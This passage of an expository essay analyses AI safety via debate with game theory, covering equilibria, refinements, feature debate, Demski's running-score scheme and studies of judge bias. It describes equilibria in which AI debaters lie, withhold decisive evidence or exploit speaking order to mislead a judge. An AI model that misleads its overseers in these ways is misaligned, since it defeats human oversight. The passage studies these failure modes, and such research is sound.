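However, the theorem covers only optimal play. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and working that out for a large range may be as hard as the original question. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 halvings. If exactly one half contained an error each time and Bob guessed which, he would reach the error about once in a million debates. Later protocols are designed to handle arguments that contain a flaw neither debater can find.

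The theorem also fixes which debater argues for which answer. It shows that the debater with the right answer can win, which is a fact about the value of the game, but it doesn't establish which answer a debater would give if it could choose.

### The judge as a chance node

Everitt and colleagues drew debate with a circle for the question, a square for each statement, a circle for the judgement and a diamond for each system's reward. The statements influence the judgement, which determines both rewards. Under the rules, each debater knows the question and everything said so far, so dotted arrows run from these to each new statement. One can add a circle for the truth, as in the drawing of the single adviser, with dotted arrows to both debaters' statements and none to the judgement. The truth can then affect the judgement only through what the debaters say, but here there are two debaters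 with opposed interests instead of one adviser. Everitt and colleagues noted that debate does not guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

As with the single adviser, drawing the judgement as a circle assumes that the judge's way of responding stays the same whatever policies the debaters follow. Irving and colleagues made the same assumption in their image experiment, where they trained the judge beforehand and then kept it fixed. Training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

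This choice makes the game easy to solve. The last speaker has heard everything and faces a fixed judge, so it can choose well without knowing anyone's policy. Each earlier speaker needs to know only the policies of those who speak after it. The relevance graph therefore has no loops, provided both debaters know the relevant facts. Hammond and colleagues showed that when all players see everything, the subgames of the diagram match those of the game tree one for one. Subgame perfection is therefore the same in either representation.

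### An adviser and a reviewer

The following example is invented. An adviser who knows the truth states either a true or a false answer. A reviewer, who also knows the truth, hears the answer and then rebuts it or concedes. The judge accepts the answer with these probabilities:

| | Reviewer concedes | Reviewer rebuts |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 80% | 70% |
| False answer | 90% | 20% |

The adviser's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, and the reviewer's is the probability that the judge rejects it. False answers do better when nobody rebuts them, because the adviser can invent them to suit the judge. They do much worse after a rebuttal, because the reviewer can point out a real flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a weaker judge sees a stronger model's answer together with a critic's stance or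 argument.

Without the reviewer, the adviser lies, because a false answer is worth 90% to it and a true one 80%. With the reviewer, we work backwards. The reviewer gains by rebutting whether the answer is true or false, so a true answer is worth 70% to the adviser and a false one 20%. The adviser therefore tells the truth, and the value of the game is 70%.

The adviser is truthful in every Nash equilibrium. If it lied with any positive probability, the reviewer's best policy would be to rebut every lie, and each lie would then succeed only 20% of the time. The adviser could succeed at least 70% of the time by telling the truth instead.

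The equilibria differ in how the reviewer would respond to a lie. If it would rebut a fraction *q* of lies, a lie would succeed with probability 0.9 − 0.7*q*. The adviser has no reason to lie as long as this is at most 0.7, which requires only *q* ≥ 2/7. A reviewer that would let five in seven lies pass is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium, because the adviser never lies. Subgame perfection requires the reviewer to rebut every lie, since rebutting is better for it once the adviser has lied. Trembling-hand perfection requires the same, because it assumes the adviser will occasionally lie by mistake.

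So the choice of equilibrium has no effect on what the adviser says or on either player's payoff, but it greatly affects how often the judge accepts a false answer when the adviser makes mistakes. Suppose the adviser mistakenly gives a false answer to one question in ten. If the reviewer rebuts every false answer, the judge accepts a false answer to 2% of all questions. If the reviewer rebuts only two in seven, this rises to 7%.

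Ganzfried (2026) notes in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that Nash equilibrium in sequential games can permit arbitrary behaviour after histories that have probability zero. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) recommends refinements to rule out such behaviour, partly because they could help game-playing programs take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

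Letting the reviewer commit first, as a Stackelberg leader, does not solve the problem. It can commit to rebutting every lie, but it gets the same 30% by committing to rebut any fraction of lies above 2/7. Dominance is more informative. Rebutting everything is dominant for the reviewer because it does better against both true and false answers. Telling the truth is not dominant for the adviser, because lying would do better, by 90% to 70%, against a reviewer that rebutted true answers and conceded false ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer protocol in which honesty is dominant for both debaters.

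Irving and colleagues worried that both debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to point out lies, having none to practise on, so that one of them could start lying again and win for a while. This example fits that sequence closely, because nothing in the reviewer's payoff keeps *q* at 1 while the adviser is truthful. The adviser still has no reason to lie if *q* drifts down to 0.5, but it does if *q* falls below 2/7. Whether training behaves like this is an empirical question.

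A less capable reviewer could be safer in this respect. If it could not tell true answers from false ones but its rebuttals worked just as well, it would have to treat both alike. Because it gains by rebutting the true answers it hears, it would also rebut any lie. The range between 2/7 and 1 exists only because the more capable reviewer can have a separate rule for situations that never arise.

The example also shows that one player can be honest in every equilibrium while the other is not. The reviewer attacks true answers in every Nash equilibrium because doing so lowers the judge's acceptance rate for them from 80% to 70%.

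### Why only the strongest answers survive

The adviser's honesty does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose one debater chooses an answer *a* from a finite list, the opponent sees it, and the two then argue in front of a fixed judge, both knowing all the relevant facts. Each answer starts a zero-sum game whose value, *v*(*a*), is the first debater's expected payoff when both sides argue as well as possible. In every Nash equilibrium, the first debater gives only answers with the highest value, *V*.

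The proof has three steps.

1. The debater can secure at least *V* by giving one of the best answers and arguing for it optimally. Its equilibrium payoff is therefore at least *V*.
2. Take any answer *a* that it gives with positive probability *p*(*a*). The opponent could always respond by arguing optimally, which would hold the debater to *v*(*a*). In equilibrium the opponent cannot gain by changing its policy, so the debater must already be getting no more than *v*(*a*) after giving that answer.
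3. The debater's overall payoff is therefore at most the sum of *p*(*a*)*v*(*a*), which is an average of numbers no greater than *V*. It can reach *V* only if every answer with positive probability is worth exactly *V*.

If every true answer is worth more than every false one, the debater tells the truth in every Nash equilibrium, and so under every refinement. Refinements can still change how the debaters would respond to answers that nobody gives, just as they can change how the reviewer would treat lies.

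Refinements can affect which answer a debater chooses only when several answers tie for the highest value. In an example from Ganzfried, a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. Both routes are worth 1 to a player that makes no mistakes. Refinements that account for the player's own possible future mistakes require it to take the payoff immediately, while others let it continue. A debater faces the same choice when it has two true answers and one of them needs a further reply to defend it. If a false answer ties with a true one, the result permits both.

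Real systems will reach an equilibrium only approximately. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near an equilibrium would still be trying to be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument". The proof gives a partial answer for this simple kind of debate. Suppose neither side can gain more than ε by changing its policy, and the best true answer is worth at least δ more than any false one. If the debater lies with probability *p*, the average in step 3 is at most *V* − *p*δ. The debater's payoff is at most ε above that average and at most ε below *V*, so *p* is at most 2ε/δ. In the adviser's case δ is 0.5, so if neither player can gain more than 5 percentage points, the adviser lies at most 20% of the time. It can reach that limit if the reviewer rebuts 9 lies in 14. A small δ is therefore enough to rule out lying in exact equilibrium, but it gives little protection when play is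 only close to equilibrium.

In the original game, by contrast, both debaters state an answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyzes this version by separating the answers from the arguments. The argument that follows each pair of answers is a zero-sum game with a value, and these values are the payoffs of a matrix game in which the debaters choose their answers. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the debaters choose simultaneously and on equal terms, each expects 0 in equilibrium. If a true answer beats every other answer, both debaters must always give it in equilibrium, because a debater whose opponent sometimes gave another answer could get more than 0 by giving the true one.

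When the debaters' rewards are opposed, honesty is guaranteed only if the true answer beats every lie. Suppose the true answer beats lie A, lie A beats lie B, and lie B beats the true answer. This game is rock-paper-scissors, and in its only Nash equilibrium each debater chooses each option a third of the time, so each lies in two debates out of three on average. Refining the equilibrium concept doesn't help, because there is no other equilibrium to select.

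### Sides assigned in advance

Irving and colleagues stressed that their game forces neither debater to lie. Both can argue for the same answer, so the scheme never explicitly trains a system to deceive. Experiments usually assign the sides, as the digit experiment did. The researchers also proposed a game in which people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They suggested assigning sides at random, since both players might otherwise be inclined to tell the truth.

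When debaters are assigned sides, one of them can win only by misleading the judge, so the claim that debaters have no reason to do so is false under any solution concept. An experiment can still measure whether the truth has the advantage that the result above requires. The digit experiment was well designed for this because the experimenters tried all nine false digits for each image and counted the liar as the winner if any of them succeeded. An honest win therefore means that the true digit beat every alternative, at least for that order of play, and a debater free to choose would have had good reason to name it. For the remaining 11% or so of images, at least one false digit won, so a debater trained to play optimally would have had a reason to name it.

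Experiments that assign sides are less informative when they compare debate with a single adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found human and AI judges less accurate with a single consultant than with debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But an adviser that chooses its own answers won't normally be wrong half the time. The table shows how much this can matter in the adviser-and-reviewer game. It gives the share of cases in which the judge accepts a true answer or rejects a false one. In the last two rows, the only change is that the judge accepts 70% of unrebutted false answers instead of 90%.

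| | Adviser alone | Adviser and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Lies accepted 90%, adviser chooses | 10% | 70% |
| Lies accepted 90%, half assigned false | 45% | 75% |
| Lies accepted 70%, adviser chooses | 80% | 70% |
| Lies accepted 70%, half assigned false | 55% | 75% |

In the first pair of rows, assigning sides makes the reviewer's contribution look half as large as it is. In the second pair, an experiment with assigned sides would find a 20-point advantage for debate, even though the reviewer makes the outcome worse. An adviser working alone would already tell the truth, since 80% is more than 70%, so the reviewer only persuades the judge to reject some true answers.

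### When the judge is also a player

A judge who wants to reach the truth may respond differently as they learn how the debaters behave. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) models debate as a three-player game. Each debater is rewarded when the judge chooses it, and the judge is rewarded for choosing a debater whose answer is correct. In the diagram, the judgement becomes a decision node (a square) with its own utility node (a diamond). The debaters' rewards are still opposed, but with a third player the equilibria need not all have the same value.

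Suppose a claim is true 60% of the time, one debater always argues for it, and the other always argues against it. The debaters know whether it is true, but the judge does not. In one equilibrium, the debaters say the same things whether or not the claim is true, and the judge always accepts it. The judge has no reason to listen because the statements carry no information, and the debaters have no reason to change what they say because it wouldn't affect the judge's decision. The judge is right 60% of the time, the same as without a debate. Economists call costless, unverifiable communication cheap talk, and *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that revealing no information is always an equilibrium of such a game.

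Subgame perfection does not exclude this equilibrium, because the judge's decision, like the firm's in the hiring game, cannot be solved separately. Trembles do not exclude it either. If the debaters' mistakes are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the judge learns nothing from them.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version for debates with assigned sides. They let the judge choose the best rule for reaching a verdict, assume that the debaters then play whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge, and show that the judge's error rate is the same as without a debate. The judge can always match that rate by ignoring the debaters, but can't improve on it. Because the debaters care only about the verdict, under any rule there is an equilibrium in which their statements don't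 depend on the truth. This is a worst-case result, and they acknowledge that other experiments have found informative debates.

Chen and colleagues tested how well language models detect errors in another model's work. They prompted the models to debate but did not train them to do so. For four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. Uninformative talk would leave a rational judge no worse off, but Chen and colleagues explain that real judges can be misled by invented evidence and overconfident claims.

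Their proof requires that a debater can make any statement, true or false. Evidence that the judge can check breaks this condition. Suppose that whenever the claim is false, there is a document proving it, which the opposing debater can show and nobody can forge. The equilibrium in which the judge ignores the debaters is still a Nash equilibrium, because the opposing debater gains nothing by showing a document that the judge would ignore. But ignoring the document is now an empty threat, since a judge who saw it would know that the claim was false and would do better to reject it. The judge's decision after seeing the document starts a subgame of the game tree, so subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out. (An influence diagram has the same subgame only if this decision has its own square and a payoff that depends only on the document and the verdict.) The opposing debater then shows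 the document whenever it exists, and the judge accepts the claim whenever no document appears, so the judge always reaches the correct verdict.

Irving and colleagues recognised this requirement when they discussed questions too large to show to a judge. The debaters may reveal small parts of the material, such as one pixel of an image, but they must be unable to lie about those parts. Irving and colleagues also observed that there is no point in debating whether a tossed coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers it.

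Even a truthful equilibrium is fragile if the judge keeps adapting and the debaters can only make assertions. Suppose the adviser in the earlier game always tells the truth, and the judge, now rewarded for being right, learns this. The judge's best reply is to accept every answer, rebutted or not. Lies would then succeed as often as true answers, so the adviser would have no reason to prefer the truth. The acceptance rates in the original example deter lies only because the judge sticks to them, even though this means rejecting 30% of true answers.

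The judge can therefore benefit from committing to a rule. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied a simpler game with one prover, which always wants the verifier to answer yes, and a verifier that wants to be right. They looked for protocols that are complete, so that some prover can always establish a true claim, and sound, so that no prover can establish a false one. The order of moves turned out to be decisive:

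- If the two choose their policies simultaneously, before seeing the question, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But so is the case in which the verifier ignores the prover.
- If the prover commits first, its best policy is to reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information against it.
- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

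*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a verifier that commits first in a game where the underlying solution may be wrong. These guarantees assume that the verifier has a perfect rule available. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that the match between Stackelberg equilibria and valid protocols fails if the verifier can keep its error rates low but not eliminate errors. A verifier that minimises its average loss may choose a rule that handles one common question well and lets the prover mislead it about rarer ones.

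How much a judge gains from commitment depends on which equilibrium would occur without it. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge who hears from an expert and a quack and chooses between them. In one equilibrium, the expert reports truthfully, and the judge does as well as under any commitment or any more elaborate debate between the two speakers. Commitment could still help the judge a great deal if the equilibrium would otherwise be one in which the judge ignores both speakers.

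## Debates in which true and false answers are equally good play

When debaters have opposed rewards and face a fixed judge, each gives only answers that earn it the highest expected reward. If a false answer ties with a true one, a debater may give either. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey analyze a simple kind of debate in which a range of answers can tie. Every equilibrium then gives the debaters the same expected payoffs, but the winning answer is exactly right in some equilibria and far off in others.

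### Revealing facts one at a time

The model is called feature debate, and the experiment with handwritten digits inspired it. A world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, like the brightness of each pixel in an image. The question asks for a quantity *f*, also between 0 and 1, that depends on some of the features. An answer's error is its distance from the true value of *f*. The debate has four steps:

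1. Both debaters see the whole world and simultaneously choose answers, *a*₁ for Debater 1 and *a*₂ for Debater 2.
2. A coin toss decides who speaks first. The debaters take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*.
3. The judge forms a final belief *b*, the value of *f* they expect given the revealed features.
4. Debater 1 receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and Debater 2 receives the negative of this. The answer closer to *b* wins.

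For example, if the judge ends at 0.7 and the answers are 0.6 and 0.2, Debater 1 gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The judge will look at only 2*N* features. They update correctly on each one but treat the features as a random sample, ignoring that the debaters chose which to reveal. The debaters never lie about a feature in this model, because the judge can check one feature per debate and an opponent could point out a lie and have it punished.

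Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth promoting in a given world if the winning answer's error is at most ε in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the outcomes of the coin tosses. A weaker definition could require only one accurate equilibrium, but if each debater expects the same payoff in every equilibrium, neither has a reason to prefer the accurate one. Averaging over equilibria would require weights, as it did for the insurance market, and the game doesn't specify any.

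### Why the best answers fill an interval

A higher final belief never hurts the debater with the higher answer, and a lower one never hurts the other debater. So the first tries to raise the judge's belief and the second tries to lower it, which leaves only the order of speaking to settle. Let *H* be the judge's final belief under optimal play when the debater with the higher answer speaks last, and *L* the belief when the other debater does. Speaking last is never a disadvantage here, so *L* is at most *H*.

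In the following invented example, *L* is 0.3, *H* is 0.7 and the truth is 0.4. Each debater reveals one feature. Three features matter and thousands do not. The judge would believe 0.25 after seeing none of the three, 0.7 after any one, 0.3 after any two, and 0.4 after all three. (These swings are consistent with Bayes' rule if each of the three values was unlikely beforehand.)

- If the debater pushing up speaks last, it reveals a relevant feature if its opponent revealed an irrelevant one, and an irrelevant feature otherwise. The judge sees exactly one relevant feature and ends at 0.7.
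- If the debater pushing down speaks last, its opponent opens with a relevant feature, since opening with an irrelevant one would let the belief end at 0.25. The last speaker adds a second relevant feature, and the judge ends at 0.3.

Because the two orders are equally likely, Debater 1's expected payoff is

½(|*L* − *a*₂| + |*H* − *a*₂|) − ½(|*L* − *a*₁| + |*H* − *a*₁|).

For any answer between *L* and *H*, the distances to the two ends add up to *H* − *L*. For an answer outside the interval, they add up to *H* − *L* plus twice its distance from the nearer end. If *d*(*a*) is the distance from *a* to the interval, which is zero for answers inside it, the expected payoff simplifies to

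*d*(*a*₂) − *d*(*a*₁).

A debater therefore does best by choosing an answer in the interval, and it makes no difference which. This is the main lemma in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. (The published proof gives half this payoff, a slip that doesn't affect which answers are optimal.) In the example:

| Answer | Error | Payoff against 0.5 | Payoff against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
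| 0.4 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

Suppose one debater gives the true answer and the other answers 0.9. If the truthful debater speaks last, the judge ends at 0.3 and the truthful debater's payoff is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the truthful debater speaks first, the judge ends at 0.7 and the payoff is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The average over the two orders is 0.2, which is also what a debater earns in either order by answering 0.7 against 0.9.

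Any two answers in the interval form an equilibrium. If both debaters say 0.4, the error is 0, and if both say 0.7, it is 0.3. If one says 0.4 and the other 0.7, whoever speaks last wins, so the error depends on a coin toss. The value of the game is 0 in every case, so we can't use it to predict which of these errors will occur.

### Refinements, mistakes and scoring rules

Subgame perfection requires the debaters to argue optimally after every pair of answers, including pairs that neither would choose. The calculation above already assumes this, so the tie remains. Eliminating dominated answers removes exactly the answers outside the interval, because those inside it all earn the same amount against any given rival answer. Letting one debater commit to an answer first doesn't break the tie, since committing to any answer in the interval secures 0. A false answer can even be dominant, so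 the dominant-strategy guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* must depend on that protocol's rules as well as on the solution concept.

Mistakes in the argument phase could still break the tie. A debater's best answer minimises the expected distance to the judge's final belief, so it is a median of the possible beliefs. When the belief is 0.3 half the time and 0.7 half the time, every number from 0.3 to 0.7 is a median. If debaters pushing the belief down are slightly more likely than those pushing it up to reveal the wrong feature on the final turn, the judge ends at 0.7 more than half the time, and 0.7 becomes the only best answer. The only best answer is 0.3 if debaters pushing up make this mistake more often, and the tie remains if both make it equally often.

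None of these patterns favours the true answer. The judge never ends at 0.4, because that would require all three relevant features and the debaters reveal only two. Trembling-hand perfection allows any pattern of small mistakes, so it can't single out the true answer here.

Changing the payoffs has a more predictable effect. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying alternatives to their scoring rule, and a simple one uses squared distances. Each debater would then aim for the mean of the judge's possible beliefs instead of a median. In the example, the only optimal answer would be 0.5, with an error of 0.1 in every equilibrium. The worst-case error would be smaller than under the original rule, but a debater who gave the true answer would lose.

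The coin toss for the speaking order also matters. If the order were fixed and known in advance, the second speaker would choose between *L* and *H* with equal probability, and the first would choose answers in the interval that average to the midpoint. In the example, the second speaker would say 0.3 or 0.7 and never do worse than tie, and the true answer would never win.

### When the only equilibrium answer is wrong

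If *L* equals *H*, the interval is a single point and only one answer is optimal. Whether that answer is true depends largely on how many features the judge lets the debaters reveal. If *f* depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the true answer is the only equilibrium answer.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found a similar effect in a model where the persuaders choose what tests to run and can make them as informative as they like. The judge sees the tests and their results and updates correctly. Because either side could reveal the truth, each side's expected payoff in equilibrium must equal what it would get from full disclosure. If the judge remained uncertain, one side could usually gain by choosing a more revealing test. The judge therefore learns the truth in every equilibrium, except in special cases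 where payoffs are linear in the judge's beliefs, so the persuaders are indifferent to what the judge learns.

When the judge lets the debaters reveal fewer features, the same opposed interests can keep the truth hidden. Suppose a claim is true exactly when 20 separate conditions all hold, and they do. The judge thinks each condition is as likely to hold as not, and each debater can reveal ten features. The debater who wants to raise the judge's belief reveals ten of the conditions. Its opponent reveals only irrelevant features, so the judge never sees the other ten conditions and gives the claim a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.001. In every equilibrium, whichever debater speaks first, both say 0.001, although the correct answer is 1.

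The exclusive-or question, which asks whether an odd number of features have the value 1, is harder still. A hallway light works this way if flipping any one of its many switches turns the light on or off. A judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down learns nothing about the light until they have seen every switch. If there are more than *N* switches, neither debater can reveal them all alone, and one of them always gains by holding back. The judge therefore ends with a probability of ½ that the light is on, and ½ is the only optimal answer. Because the light is either on or off, the error is ½ in every equilibrium. The debate leaves the judge no worse informed, but a debater who gave the true answer would lose.

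A milder case is independent evidence on a yes-or-no question, where the correct answer is the probability of "yes" given all the facts. Each fact multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever other facts the judge has seen. Each debater reveals its *N* strongest facts, so the order doesn't matter and the equilibrium answer is unique.

The judge's final probability can still be far from the one that all the facts support. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each debater reveals one fact. One fact is four times as likely if the answer is "yes", and three others are each twice as likely if the answer is "no". The debaters reveal the strong fact for "yes" and one of the weaker facts for "no", which gives odds of 4 to 2, or a probability of 67% for "yes". All four facts together give odds of 4 to 8, or 33%. With three turns each, the debater arguing for "no" could reveal all three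 of its facts, and the judge would reach 33%.

The rule for weighing evidence can make the same difference. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) studies two advocates who choose which measurements to show someone who averages whatever they see. One advocate wants a high result and the other a low one. Each holds many measurements, of which a fifth are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the correct average is 5. If every measurement has a preassigned weight that is lost when the measurement is withheld, all Nash equilibria lead to the same result. With equal total weights for the two sides, that result approaches 5 as the number of measurements grows, because the more numerous 4s carry more total weight than the 9s. If each advocate can instead move all its weight onto the measurements it shows, the 9s and 4s count equally and the result is 6.5.

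Some limits on patience are less damaging. Kovařík and Carey also analyze debates in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, so that the judge gradually learns its value. If the first feature can change the answer by at most *C*/2, the second by at most *C*/4, and so on, the error in every equilibrium is at most *C*/2^*k*, where *k* is √*N* rounded down and *N* is the number of statements each debater makes. With 100 statements each, the bound is about a thousandth of *C*.

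### Swapping the speaking order as a test

When the debaters' answers lie in the interval, the last speaker always gains the distance between the answers. If the answers are 0.3 and 0.7, each debater gains 0.4 by speaking last and loses 0.4 by speaking first. The worst equilibrium error is at least half the width of the interval, because the truth is always at least that far from one end. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate by swapping the speaking order. If this changes the payoffs substantially, the debate is probably far from truth promoting.

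The hallway light can produce an extreme version of this effect. Suppose there are more than 2*N* switches, the judge thinks switches are almost always down, and all of them are in fact up. Each switch a debater reveals flips the judge between near certainty that the light is off and near certainty that it is on. The last speaker can reveal either one more switch or an irrelevant feature, and so can choose which of the two the judge ends up believing. Almost every answer from 0 to 1 is then optimal. The judge would rarely face such a world if its expectations were accurate, but might face it often if they were mistaken.

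Stalling also gives the last speaker an advantage. Suppose a contract lacks a signature, which would make it void, but a later waiver fixes the problem, and the judge initially thought both unlikely. A debater who reveals the missing signature sends the judge's belief that the contract is valid to 0, and its opponent must use a turn to reveal the waiver. If the remedy has several parts, the reply takes several turns. The honest debater can reveal some remedies in advance, but if there are more possible problems than it has turns, an opponent who speaks last can raise one that the honest debater has no turn left to answer.

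The test can miss errors. If both debaters say 0.7 in the earlier example, swapping the order changes nothing, although the error is 0.3. Assigning them the answers 0 and 1 would be more informative, because the judge would then end at 0.3 under one order and 0.7 under the other. Even with these assigned answers, the test would miss the errors in the 20-condition, exclusive-or and independent-evidence examples, where both orders lead to the same wrong belief.

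Human judges can also favor the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where neither side was told to use manipulative rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%. Feature debate cannot produce a first-speaker advantage, though Kovařík and Carey noted that anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on early information, might cause one in practice. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% between stories among judges who explained their decisions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard each story was.

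### What feature debate leaves out

The most important thing feature debate leaves out is the ability to make a broad claim and defend it in detail. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, one debater could say that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other could reply that it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim commits its speaker to further claims about smaller details, until the disagreement narrows to a pixel the judge can check. In feature debate, the judge learns only from the individual features they see.

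Adding such claims would solve some of the examples above. In the case with 20 conditions, the honest debater could challenge its opponent to name one that fails, and the judge could check it. For a light with 20 switches, the debaters could state whether each half of the disputed range has an odd or even number of raised switches and keep halving, as in the prime-counting example, until they reach a single switch in at most five steps. These examples therefore don't show that debate in general fails on such questions. Kovařík and Carey use them to illustrate problems that could reappear in richer debates, such as when the shortest convincing argument for the truth is longer than the judge can follow.

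The model also assumes that the debaters know everything relevant and argue perfectly, and that the judge's initial expectations are accurate. Its judge ignores the fact that the debaters select what to reveal, which is unrealistic but keeps the analysis simple. A judge who took this into account would have to know how the debaters make that selection, and the debate would again become a three-player game.

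## Debate with running scores

When a judge names a winner only at the end, a losing debater has nothing to lose by lying. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski proposed scoring each statement as it is made, with non-zero-sum rewards. Honest play is only one of several equilibria in the resulting game.

### A score after every rebuttal

Demski started from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that whenever an option would violate a person's values, someone could explain to that person why. He extended it to arguments, hypothesizing that if an argument is bad, there is a convincing explanation of what is wrong with it, and if that explanation is itself bad, there is a convincing explanation of that too. Demski called these explanations "defeaters", but I will call them "rebuttals".

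The game has three rules:

1. One player opens with a proposal.
2. The players then take turns, and each either rebuts the previous statement or concedes. The debate may also stop at random after any turn.
3. The judge assesses each rebuttal as if nobody were going to answer it. A convincing rebuttal earns its author 1 point and costs the opponent 2. Conceding earns nothing, and neither does an unconvincing rebuttal.

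In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person might have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gets 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then points out that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second system concedes, leaving each system with a score of −1.

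The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might stop before anyone answers a lie. Suppose it stops after each turn with probability *s*. With a penalty of 1, a player who falsely rebuts a true statement gains 1 immediately and loses 1 with probability at most 1 − *s*. It expects to gain at least *s*, so it would always rebut. With a penalty of 2, a lie that will be answered if the debate continues has an expected gain of 1 − 2(1 − *s*), which is negative if *s* is below one half. A player who has lost the argument then does better to concede. Because points accumulate, this is also true late in the debate, whatever the player said earlier.

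Demski saw another advantage in rewards that are not opposed. If researchers had a tool that detected lying inside a neural network, they could penalise lies without disrupting the game, because both players are supposed to be honest. He thought the same penalty might stall training in an ordinary debate, where one side is expected to defend a worse answer.

He argued that honest play is an equilibrium because an honest opponent would immediately expose a false rebuttal but concede to a true one. He added that it may not be the only equilibrium, because every true statement may also have a false rebuttal that convinces the judge at first.

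### The equilibria when everything has a rebuttal

Demski's analysis was informal, but a simple version of the game can be solved exactly. Suppose both players know what is true and can always find a convincing rebuttal, and that a rebuttal is true exactly when the statement it rebuts is false. After each turn, including the opening, the debate stops with probability *s*, where 0 < *s* < 1/2.

A player who concedes gets nothing more. A player who rebuts gets 1, and then loses 2 if the debate continues and the opponent answers. If the opponent would answer with probability *r*, rebutting is worth

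1 − 2(1 − *s*)*r*,

assuming the player concedes after that. Rebutting is therefore better than conceding when *r* is below 1/(2(1 − *s*)) and worse when *r* is above it. With *s* = 0.2 the threshold is 62.5%, and it approaches 50% as *s* approaches zero.

At least four kinds of play are equilibria:

- **Honest play.** Both players rebut false statements and concede to true ones. Truthfully rebutting a lie earns 1, because the opponent concedes. Falsely rebutting a true statement is certain to draw an answer, so it loses points on average.
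- **The mirror image.** Both players rebut true statements and concede to false ones. Falsely rebutting a true statement now earns 1, and truthfully rebutting a lie loses points on average.
- **One-sided play.** One player rebuts everything and the other concedes to everything. The first player's rebuttals never draw an answer, while any rebuttal by the second would certainly draw one.
- **Mixed play.** Both players rebut every statement with probability 1/(2(1 − *s*)), whether or not it is true. Allowing for the chance that the debate stops first, each statement has exactly a 50% chance of drawing a rebuttal. The expected loss of 1 cancels the point gained by rebutting, so the players are indifferent.

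The opening earns no points, so the opener only wants to avoid a rebuttal. It tells the truth in honest play and lies in the mirror image. In the other equilibria its chance of being rebutted doesn't depend on what it says, so it has no reason to prefer either. With *s* = 0.2, the expected scores are:

| Equilibrium | Opening statement | Opener's score | Responder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | True | 0 | 0 |
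| Mirror image | False | 0 | 0 |
| Opener rebuts everything | Either | 0 | 0 |
| Responder rebuts everything | Either | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Mixed play | Either | −1 | 0 |

All of these equilibria are subgame perfect. Both players see every statement and the judge follows a fixed rule, so each turn starts a subgame. The comparison between rebutting and conceding applies at every turn, whether or not the equilibrium policies lead there. Checking deviations at a single turn is enough, because the probability that the debate is still going shrinks towards zero, so distant turns contribute almost nothing to the expected score.

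Requiring equilibria to survive small mistakes doesn't single out honest play either. In the honest, mirror-image and one-sided equilibria, either rebutting or conceding is always strictly better, and it remains better if mistakes are rare enough. Mixed play also survives because both actions already occur at every turn.

Letting the responder commit to a policy in advance makes things worse. It would choose to rebut everything, which gives it 0.8, because if it committed to honesty, the opener would tell the truth and the responder would get 0.

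A known time limit is also harmful. On the last possible turn, a player can rebut without risk, so it does. On the turn before, a rebuttal would certainly draw an answer if the debate continued, so that player concedes. The player before that can therefore rebut safely, and so on back to the start. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the player with the last turn rebuts everything and the other player always concedes. Subgame perfection therefore selects an equilibrium without regard to the truth.

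Three rows of the table have identical scores and similar transcripts, in which an opening statement is followed by a concession unless the debate has already stopped. Demski noted that players should concede as soon as possible in the honest equilibrium, so early concessions don't indicate a problem. Someone who sees only the scores and transcripts also can't tell whether the responder conceded because the statement was true.

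### Shah's reply

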